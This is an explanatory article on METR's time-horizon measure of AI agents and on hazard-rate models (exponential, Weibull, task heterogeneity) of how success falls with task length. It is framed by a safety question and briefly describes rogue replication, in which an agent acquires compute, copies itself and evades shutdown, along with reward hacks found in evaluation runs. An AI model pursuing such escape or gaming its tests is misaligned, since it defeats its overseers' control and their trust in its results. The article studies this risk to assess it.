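# How AI agents' success falls with task length, and how reliable a dangerous agent would have to be

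## What is an AI agent's time horizon?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it takes many steps towards a goal instead of giving one answer. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. The usual measure of this decline is the time horizon, the task length at which an agent has a given chance of success, most often 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes it.

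An agent that completes a month-long plan once in a hundred tries is useless for ordinary work, because someone has to check and redo the other ninety-nine. The same agent might still be dangerous if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers and users did not intend. A one percent success rate might be enough if the agent can try often and a single success does lasting damage, but the danger might be almost zero if every failure alerts somebody who then shuts the agent down.

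An agent's ability to carry out long plans matters for safety because the most worrying harms take many steps. Kwa and colleagues name two: the autonomous development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and self-replication outside human control. In rogue replication, an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run without human permission. It would have to buy or steal computing power, set up a working copy of itself, and keep that copy away from people who want to switch it off. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour's worth of work is unlikely to manage all this. In its June progress report, METR (2026) expected more robust "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission, to become substantially more plausible within months. Many leading developers have also promised to base their safeguards on their models' measured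 capabilities, so the way an agent's capacity for long work is measured can affect which safeguards they choose.

### How METR measures it

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The first version had 170, nearly all of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A collection called HCAST supplied 97, which take people anywhere from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 are single steps of a developer's work, one to 30 seconds long, which METR wrote so that it could also measure models from before 2023. (GPT-2, from 2019, comes out with a time horizon of two seconds.)

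In one of the three-second tasks, the agent has to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors. Each is a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up. METR explains on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task.

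METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For the 2025 paper, it collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. For example, if the successful attempts take one hour and four hours, the task's length is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

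METR then gives each task to an agent, which consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. The agent can work up to a limit on time and text. In the 2025 paper, each agent made about eight attempts per task; METR now runs six. Staff and language models search the records for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing what the task requires, and human reviewers rescore those runs where necessary. METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the passing score at human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

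Some tasks are so similar that an agent that can do one can probably do the others. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) groups the roughly 230 tasks in the enlarged suite into about 80 families of similar tasks, with one to 20 tasks in each. To keep large families from dominating, Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

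### The formula, with an example

What remains is to draw a curve through the passes and fails. METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes, to the logarithm of task length. Written out, the probability S that an agent succeeds at a task of length t is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each agent. The first, h, is the 50 percent time horizon: when t equals h, S is one half for any β. The second, the slope β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + e^−x). The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h/t)^β, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by the same factor, 2^−β.

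To find the 80 percent time horizon, set S to 0.8 and solve for t, which gives h divided by 4^(1/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's model o3 has a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes. If β is 0.86, its 80 percent horizon is 22 minutes. This slope is made up, chosen to put the 80 percent horizon at a fifth of the 50 percent one, a typical gap in their data. For an eight-hour task, t/h is 480/110, or 4.36. Raising that to the power 0.86 gives 3.55, so S is 1/(1 + 3.55), or about 22 percent. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.55.

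The same calculation for a working month of 167 hours gives a success rate of about 2 percent, or one success in fifty tries. The longest task in the 2025 suite took 30 hours, so this figure comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve and is unreliable. Yet the part of the curve where success is rare matters most for an agent that needs to succeed only once.

### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long a person would take to do the task, which is a measure of its difficulty, not to how long an agent can run before it breaks down. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go the code that a person would write in stages.

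A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can be relied on for every task shorter than two hours. Half the attempts fail at the horizon itself, and tasks of the same length vary considerably in how hard they are for an agent. One of the 2025 paper's main authors points out, in a note for METR on the method's limits, that when errors are costly and hard to spot, automation is worthwhile only if the success rate is at least 98 percent.

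The human in the definition is also a newcomer, because METR's contractors start a task without knowing the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. By that ratio, a "two-hour task" could take someone who knows the project seven to 24 minutes.

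An agent's time horizon varies with the kind of work. The METR author reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, in part because the models perceive images poorly. An agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on these visual tasks. The author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. A misaligned agent's plan might mix several kinds of work, and its software horizon is a poor guide to how well it would do the parts that are not software.

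### Measurements at the end of 2026

METR (2026) released a larger suite in January, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, and re-estimated 14 models on it. Some of the results:

| Model | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 min | 1.6 min to 7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
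| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists time horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. These values are not definitive, because in March METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure that had affected its measurements.

By then the test was becoming too easy for the models. To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Understanding AI reported that the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

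On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. If that figure is a 50 percent horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, it is about 20 times o3's.

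Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. It has since grown faster. The doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024 in METR's January figures, and 3.6 months in Faisal's account of the November update.

The models did worse on the new open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a program can check, such as code and mathematics, but much less easily on work where success is vague or takes a long time to appear. A week-long horizon therefore describes performance on checkable work. It is unclear how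 much of a harmful plan would be checkable, since breaking into a server has a clear outcome but deciding whom to deceive, and how, requires judgment.

### Limits of the data

METR's staff stress that the estimates are rough. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on the older task suite at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR staff member wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The larger suite narrowed the interval, but its upper end was still 2.3 times the estimate.

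A shortage of long tasks explains much of this width. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those; the other 26 lengths are estimates. Mid-length tasks were also scarce. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of how people read the chart, counts only 14 samples between one and four hours, the range in which the horizons of the best models of 2025 fell. Since the topics of these samples are public, a developer could train a model towards them and raise its score, perhaps without meaning to. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that around a third of the HCAST tasks in the suite have solutions that appear in models' training data. An agent can pass such a task by remembering the answer, which doesn't show that it could have worked the answer out. If this happens on only some tasks, it is hard to tell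 how much it inflates the horizons.

The human times are also uncertain, but METR treats each one as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis without that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The note on limits, written by someone at METR, similarly stands by the long-run slope and puts much less weight on the exact value for any one model. However, judging how dangerous a particular agent is depends on that value.

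A larger doubt is whether time horizons measured on test tasks carry over to real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", for instance whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved over time about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizon for the same models was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam had to convert scores on a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons to make the comparison, so the exact multiples are uncertain.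 But shorter horizons in real work would fit METR's findings on messy tasks, and the conversion alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

METR's curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the short tasks and the long tasks separately. As a result, an agent's 80 percent horizon can fall when the agent improves on tasks it seldom completes, even if it has become no worse at any task. The METR author would prefer a more flexible curve, but says that the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tried such a curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, with 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere.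 Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases on METR's scale.

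## Why might success halve with each added stretch of work?

METR's S-shaped curve describes how an agent's success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that success falls because an agent runs the same small risk of failing in every minute of a task, where minutes are measured by how long a human would need. Such an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, because each added stretch of work of a fixed length halves its chance of success.

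### Survival analysis

Ord borrowed the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard rate λ(t) is the chance of the event in the next short stretch of time, given that it hasn't happened yet, divided by the length of that stretch. Few people die at the age of 105, because few live that long, but the hazard rate at 105 is very high. Adding up the hazard rate from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard Λ(t), and S(t) = e^(−Λ(t)).

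For AI agents, researchers can sometimes observe when the event happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 20 steps and recorded the step at which each one ended its episode, so the hazard at every step can be estimated directly. METR's data show whether an attempt passed or failed, but not when it went wrong. Ord therefore uses task length in place of time, so S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t. This treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls this the prefix assumption and points out that METR's data cannot test it, because they never include the same task at two lengths.

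### From subtasks to a half-life

Suppose a task consists of N subtasks of equal length, and the agent has to succeed at all of them. If it succeeds at each with probability r, whatever happens in the others, its chance of completing the task is r^N. When r is 99 percent, the agent completes about 90 percent of tasks with ten subtasks, half of those with 69, and a quarter of those with 138.

To get a curve in terms of task length, let each subtask take a human d minutes. A task of t minutes then has t/d subtasks, and

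S(t) = r^(t/d)

Now let h be the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, so that r^(h/d) = 1/2. Raising both sides to the power t/h gives r^(t/d) = 2^(−t/h), and therefore

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Both r and d have dropped out, leaving h as the only parameter. It is both the 50 percent time horizon and the half-life. Statisticians usually write the same curve as e^(−λt), where the hazard rate λ is constant and equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by h. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 0.58 percent chance of failing in each part of a task that would take a human one minute.

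### What a constant hazard rate implies

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. If an agent completes a day's work half the time and is given two days' work, it gets through the first day in half of its attempts and the second in half of those, so it completes the whole task 25 percent of the time. It would complete five days' work about 3 percent of the time. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work doesn't count as able to do two days' work just by repeating the process. Its 25 percent success rate is below the 50 percent required for a two-day horizon. The same happens under a stricter standard, where an agent that is 80 percent reliable over one day is only 64 percent reliable over two.

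The risk also doesn't depend on how far the agent has come. If it reaches Tuesday morning without a fatal mistake, it is as likely to get through Tuesday as it was to get through Monday. Ord remarks that this would be surprising for something that reasons. One might expect an agent to do better on Tuesday because it knows the project by then, or worse because it has more to keep track of.

The chance of success also doesn't depend on how the task is divided. If the agent has to complete every part, its chance is the same for one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks, so nobody has to decide what counts as a subtask.

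If developers halve an agent's hazard rate, all its horizons double, whether at 50, 80 or 99 percent. METR found that the 50 and 80 percent horizons both doubled about every seven months, which Ord explains by the hazard rate halving at that pace. Each time the hazard rate halves, the probability of success on a task of fixed length rises to its square root. An agent that completes a long plan 6 percent of the time would complete it 25 percent of the time after one halving and 50 percent after two.

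Cutting the hazard rate by some factor throughout a task lengthens every horizon by that factor only if the hazard rate is constant. The version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* on Forethought's website mistakenly extends this to survival curves of any shape. If the rate falls in proportion to 1/√t as the task goes on, the cumulative hazard grows with √t, and halving the rate makes every horizon four times as long. We therefore can't tell from equal doubling times at 50 and 80 percent how fast the hazard rate was falling as agents improved.

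### How well the curve fits

Kwa and colleagues plotted the success rates of six agents on tasks of different lengths and drew METR's curve through each plot. Ord added an exponential curve to each. Overall, the exponential fitted about as well as METR's curve, though it was better for some agents and worse for others. Ord ran no formal test of fit and called the results "merely suggestive". Ord also compared the 80 percent horizon with the 50 percent horizon. If the hazard rate is constant, the 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

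Ord preferred the exponential because it fit the data about as well with one adjustable number per agent, while METR's curve has two, the horizon h and the slope β. A curve with more adjustable numbers can more easily fit random noise, so an equally good fit is weaker evidence for it. Ord also considered the exponential more plausible before seeing any data, since it is the simplest survival curve.

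A later test by METR gives this some support. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted several curves to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the missing results. METR's own curve, with a single slope shared by all agents, predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each agent added more noise than information. This favours describing each agent by one number, but not necessarily the exponential, which METR did not include in the comparison.

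METR's curve can also arise from a model that describes each agent with one number, so simplicity doesn't settle the choice of curve either. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* starts from the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard subtask. In his model, the agent and the task each get a set of random draws. A more capable agent gets more draws, and so does a longer task. The agent succeeds if the highest draw is one of its own. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent's chance of success is its share of all the draws, which gives METR's curve with β equal to 1. The slopes Hilton computed from METR's data for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Ord replied that the constant-hazard model was a first-order approximation and a null hypothesis, and that he expected something better to replace it.

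The two curves are hard to tell apart near the horizon and very different far beyond it:

| Task length | Success with a constant hazard rate | Success on METR's curve with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50 percent horizon | 93% | 91% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 67% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 33% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 9% |

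o3's horizon is 110 minutes, so a working month is 91 half-lives. If the hazard rate were constant, o3 would succeed at a month-long task less than once in a trillion trillion attempts, compared with one in fifty on METR's curve with the made-up slope. At the lower rate, no realistic number of attempts would make a month-long plan dangerous.

Ord claimed only that the hazard rate is roughly constant and that the data gave no reason to assume a systematic change. He left open whether the pattern holds for other sets of tasks. In at least one case, success doesn't seem to fall with length. METR (2026), a January note on the limits of time horizons, mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between what a freelance programming job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. Pay should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes, and the note's author doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

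In METR's data, people's success rate fell more slowly with task length than an exponential would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, that would imply about 0.4 percent success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20 percent. Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at repairing earlier mistakes. The data also pool people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

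### Counting subtasks

Oliver Sourbut takes subtasks more literally and argues that time horizons are mostly not about time. He treats a task's length as a rough count of the somewhat challenging things someone must get right to complete it. Each task's subtasks are drawn from a large pool, longer tasks have more of them, and the hazard rate is the fraction of the pool that the agent cannot yet do. An agent that can do 98 percent of the pool completes half of the tasks with 34 subtasks and about a third of those with 50.

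Sourbut's best guess is that this fraction shrinks because developers train on ever more data, though he is unsure why it shrinks at this rate. If he is right, training on programming would do little to extend an agent's horizon in persuasion or laboratory work.

In Sourbut's account, whether an agent succeeds depends mainly on which subtasks the task happens to contain, whereas the usual constant hazard rate model assumes it depends on chance during each attempt. Both accounts give the same success curve, but they differ on repeated attempts, because an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when METR had one agent attempt the same task repeatedly, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts were independent. Much of the uncertainty therefore seems to be about whether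 a particular agent can do a particular task, although Sourbut allows that an agent succeeds at some subtasks only some of the time.

### The same argument about generated text

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar argument about language models before anyone measured time horizons. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far, including what it has already written. After a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike anything a person would have written, which its training has prepared it for less well. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and these errors are independent, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This is the subtask formula r^N, with tokens as the subtasks. It appears in LeCun's slides for a seminar at New York University, which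 PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun and calculates the half-lives. An error rate of 1 percent per token gives a half-life of about 70 tokens, and a rate of 0.1 percent gives about 700. Agents that finish tasks that would take a person hours or days write far more tokens than that. To get through 100,000 tokens half the time, an agent could make only one fatal error per 144,000 tokens or so on average. So either models make errors extremely rarely, or most of their errors are not fatal.

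The second explanation is more plausible. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model that reasons in writing can give a wrong answer, then notice and correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another notes that many different texts can be acceptable answers, so departing from one of them isn't necessarily an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

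Some failures also have little to do with length. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) studies a problem in which a model has to find a path through a network. In training, the model can learn a shortcut that leaves it unable to choose the first step, although it would complete the path perfectly if given that step. Software that lets a model backtrack and plan may correct errors that accumulate along the way, but it cannot correct this failure.

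### Which assumptions fail

LeCun's argument and the subtask derivation both assume that agents can't recover from errors, but current agents sometimes can. Kwa and colleagues examined samples of failed attempts and found that 12 of 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Success can still fall exponentially with task length when agents recover from errors. If an agent quickly fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, mistakes that cause failure are a tenth as common and the half-life is ten times as long, but the curve is still exponential. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence for Ord's suggestion that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

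The shape does change if the agent can return to an old mistake at any time. Miranda proposes comparing the exponential with a process that moves between being on track and off track. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of going off track at each step, and a 10 percent chance of getting back at each step once it is off, it will be on track about 91 percent of the time in the long run. Its success rate then levels off instead of falling towards zero, so a model that rules out this kind of recovery makes long tasks look harder than they are.

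Subtasks are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that has understood a project correctly on Monday will probably understand it on Tuesday too, so success on one day makes success on the next more likely. If it completes each day's work half the time, its chance of completing both days is 25 percent when the days are independent and 50 percent when they always succeed or fail together. This correlation makes success fall more slowly with task length than an exponential curve would. Small mistakes that don't end the attempt can make it fall faster, for example when untidy code from Monday makes a fatal mistake on Tuesday more likely.

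The exponential remains a good approximation when difficulty varies within a task, provided that long and short tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard subtasks, because the average risk per minute is then the same for both. It fits less well when some whole tasks are harder than others. Suppose that an agent completes a day's work 90 percent of the time on easy projects and 10 percent of the time on hard ones, and that half of all projects are easy. Its average success rate over one day is 50 percent. Over ten days, it completes 35 percent of the easy projects and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of about 17 percent. A constant hazard rate that matched the one-day average would give 0.1 percent.

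METR's tasks do differ in this way, even at the same length. Ord notes in a footnote that a constant hazard rate could hold for each individual task without showing up in the average. Zhao shows that every version of METR's curve with a slope of 1 or less is also an average of exponential curves with different half-lives, so Ord's mechanism could still be right even if METR's curve fits the data better. Errors in the recorded human times flatten the curve further, since a 40-minute task recorded as two hours looks like an unusually easy two-hour task. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

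Longer tasks may be harder per minute than short ones. A long project requires planning, keeping the parts consistent and changing the plan when a part fails, while a ten-minute task requires little of this. If so, success would fall faster as tasks get longer than it does within any one task, and the real curve would be steeper than the exponential.

The last assumption, that every step is necessary, fails whenever there is more than one way to do something. If either of two independent methods would complete a step and each works 90 percent of the time, the agent completes the step 99 percent of the time. An agent trying to obtain computing power could approach several providers and would need only one of them. The assumption underestimates this agent's chances, especially if longer plans leave more room for alternatives. It is more accurate for an agent that has to stay unnoticed, because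 a mistake at any step can expose it.

More of these errors flatten the real curve than steepen it, so a constant hazard rate probably understates how often agents succeed on tasks much longer than their horizons. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data.

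## Does the risk of failure change as a task goes on?

Ord changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who refitted METR's data in January 2026 with a curve that lets the hazard rate rise or fall. The fitted rate fell for every AI model, and for people too. In November, Zhao objected that the fitted rate can fall even if the risk never goes down during any single task. If the hazard rate does fall, an agent that has got through the first week of a long plan is less likely to fail in the second week than it was in the first, and if the rate rises, it is more likely to.

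### The Weibull curve

Hamilton used the Weibull curve, which adds one number, κ (kappa), to the exponential:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When t equals h, the exponent is −1 for any κ, so h is still the 50 percent horizon. The cumulative hazard is 0.693 × (t/h)^κ, and its slope at t is the hazard rate:

λ(t) = 0.693 × (κ/h) × (t/h)^(κ−1)

If κ is 1, the last factor equals 1 and the hazard rate is constant, which gives the exponential again. If κ is below 1, the rate falls with time, as it does for a batch of light bulbs in which the faulty ones burn out early. With κ at 0.6, for example, it drops by 24 percent each time t doubles. If κ is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for machine parts that wear out. With κ at 1.5, it rises by 41 percent each time t doubles.

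| Task length | κ = 0.37 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 1 (constant) | κ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50 percent horizon | 74% | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| Half the horizon | 58% | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 41% | 35% | 25% | 14% |
| Four times the horizon | 31% | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

A lower κ flattens the curve. If two agents have the same horizon, the one with the lower κ does worse on tasks shorter than that horizon and better on longer ones.

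Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models keep failing at random throughout. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but κ had no clear relation to model size. If that holds, making models bigger would extend their time horizons without making their curves look more like the human one.

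The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's S-shaped curve for seven models and worse for seven, and an analysis that combined all the models slightly favoured METR's curve. In METR's test on unseen families of tasks, the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's curve did with a separate slope for each agent. The uncertainty about which curve is right matters a great deal for predictions at very high reliability or for very long tasks, but hardly at all for whether the hazard rate rises or falls. With β equal to 1, METR's curve has a hazard rate of 1/(h + t), which also falls, to half its starting value when t equals h.

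Hamilton cautioned that longer tasks are usually also harder, so the data cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. Hamilton also noted that the estimates of κ and the overall hazard rate depend on each other, and that there is little data for either, particularly for older models that failed almost every task beyond the shortest ones.

Occasional failures on trivial tasks could also lower κ. METR found that its fitted curve is very sensitive to them. When it altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became much steeper, and the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. The Weibull curve can fit the same failures only by becoming flatter. If an agent fails a one-minute task because it misread how to submit the answer, the fitted hazard rate starts high and then appears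 to fall.

### Ord's change of mind

Ord accepted in February that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", because κ, the Weibull curve's shape parameter, was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit from the Weibull curve would not have settled the question by itself, since the exponential is a special case of that curve and so can never fit better.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models attempted the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in their horizon estimates are highly correlated between models for this reason. A quirk in the set of tasks would also push every model's κ in the same direction.

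Ord describes the values of κ as clustered around 0.6, at the lower end of Hamilton's range, with little change over the years. Newer models improved because their hazard rate was lower at every point in a task. If κ is 0.6, developers can double an agent's time horizon by cutting its hazard rate by only about a third, whereas they would have to halve the rate if it were constant throughout a task. The hazard rate would then have fallen more slowly than Ord first supposed from the growth in time horizons.

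Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fit the pattern. It had an excellent 50 percent horizon but an unremarkable 80 percent horizon, a gap that a low κ produces. Ord therefore expected its κ to be closer to the human value, but it was similar to that of other AI models, while its overall hazard rate was similar to that of people. Ord was "pretty puzzled" and suggested that the data for any one model are noisy.

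A mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which METR corrected a month later, may explain part of this. It made all the curves slightly too flat, which raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models and lowered 80 percent horizons generally. The correction reduced the 50 percent horizons of recent models by at most 20 percent, so noise probably accounts for much of the rest. In Zhao's later fits to the original suite, the slope for Opus 4.5 is in the middle of the slopes for the five leading models.

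### A falling average without a falling risk

Hamilton and Ord both infer what happens during a task by comparing different tasks. Zhao objects that this comparison also reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The hazard rate is constant within each task. The last column below gives the average risk of failing per hour since the previous row.

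| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall | Overall risk per added hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The overall risk falls by almost two thirds, even though the risk on each task does not fall as the agent works on it. Hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes. By eight hours, easy tasks account for 99 percent of them, so from then on the overall risk is almost the same as the risk on easy tasks. A Weibull curve drawn through the one-hour and eight-hour results has a κ of 0.67, well within Hamilton's range, and is less than four percentage points off at two and four hours. Someone who saw only the overall column would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

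Demographers have studied this effect since the 1970s. In a mixed population, the frail tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors falls even if nobody becomes healthier. Similarly, the failure rate of the batch of light bulbs falls because the faulty bulbs drop out.

Zhao gives the hazard within a task its own shape parameter, k. This hazard rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1, while κ describes only the curve across tasks. In Zhao's model, every task has the same k but its own level of difficulty. A curve across tasks with shape κ can arise from any k that is at least as large as κ, given a suitable spread of difficulty. An estimated κ of 0.6 therefore rules out a k of 0.5, but it is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises. Zhao gives three versions of the model, with k at 0.8, 1 and 2, that produce exactly the same version of METR's curve,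 so more data of the same kind could not distinguish between them.

A steep curve would be more informative, because no mixture of constant hazard rates can produce a curve with METR's slope β above 1. A slope above 1 means that the 80 percent horizon is more than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio is 0.25, almost exactly on the boundary.

METR's tasks do seem to differ enough for this to matter. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted a model that lets each task be harder or easier than its length predicts. He found that a sizable proportion of tasks were as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long. A statistician who works with METR replied that some of this spread probably comes from tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. Real differences in difficulty and errors in the estimated lengths would both flatten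 the curve across tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, which is another reason not to read the curve as the history of a single attempt. If it were one, an agent would run a considerable risk of failing in the first two minutes, almost none for the next 28, and then a considerable risk again. It is hard to see why half an hour's work would follow this pattern. A simpler explanation is that METR's 20-minute tasks happen not to be much harder for AI than its five-minute tasks.

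### Running the same task twice

Repeated attempts at one task help to separate the two explanations, because the task's difficulty stays the same. If the hazard rate within a task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a two-hour task as in one attempt at a four-hour task of the same kind, because each requires getting through four hours of work. This is true of every task, so it is also true of any mixture of tasks. In the example above, the agent succeeds in both attempts on 25 percent of one-hour hard tasks and 84 percent of one-hour easy tasks. The average is 55 percent, the same as for one attempt at a two-hour task.

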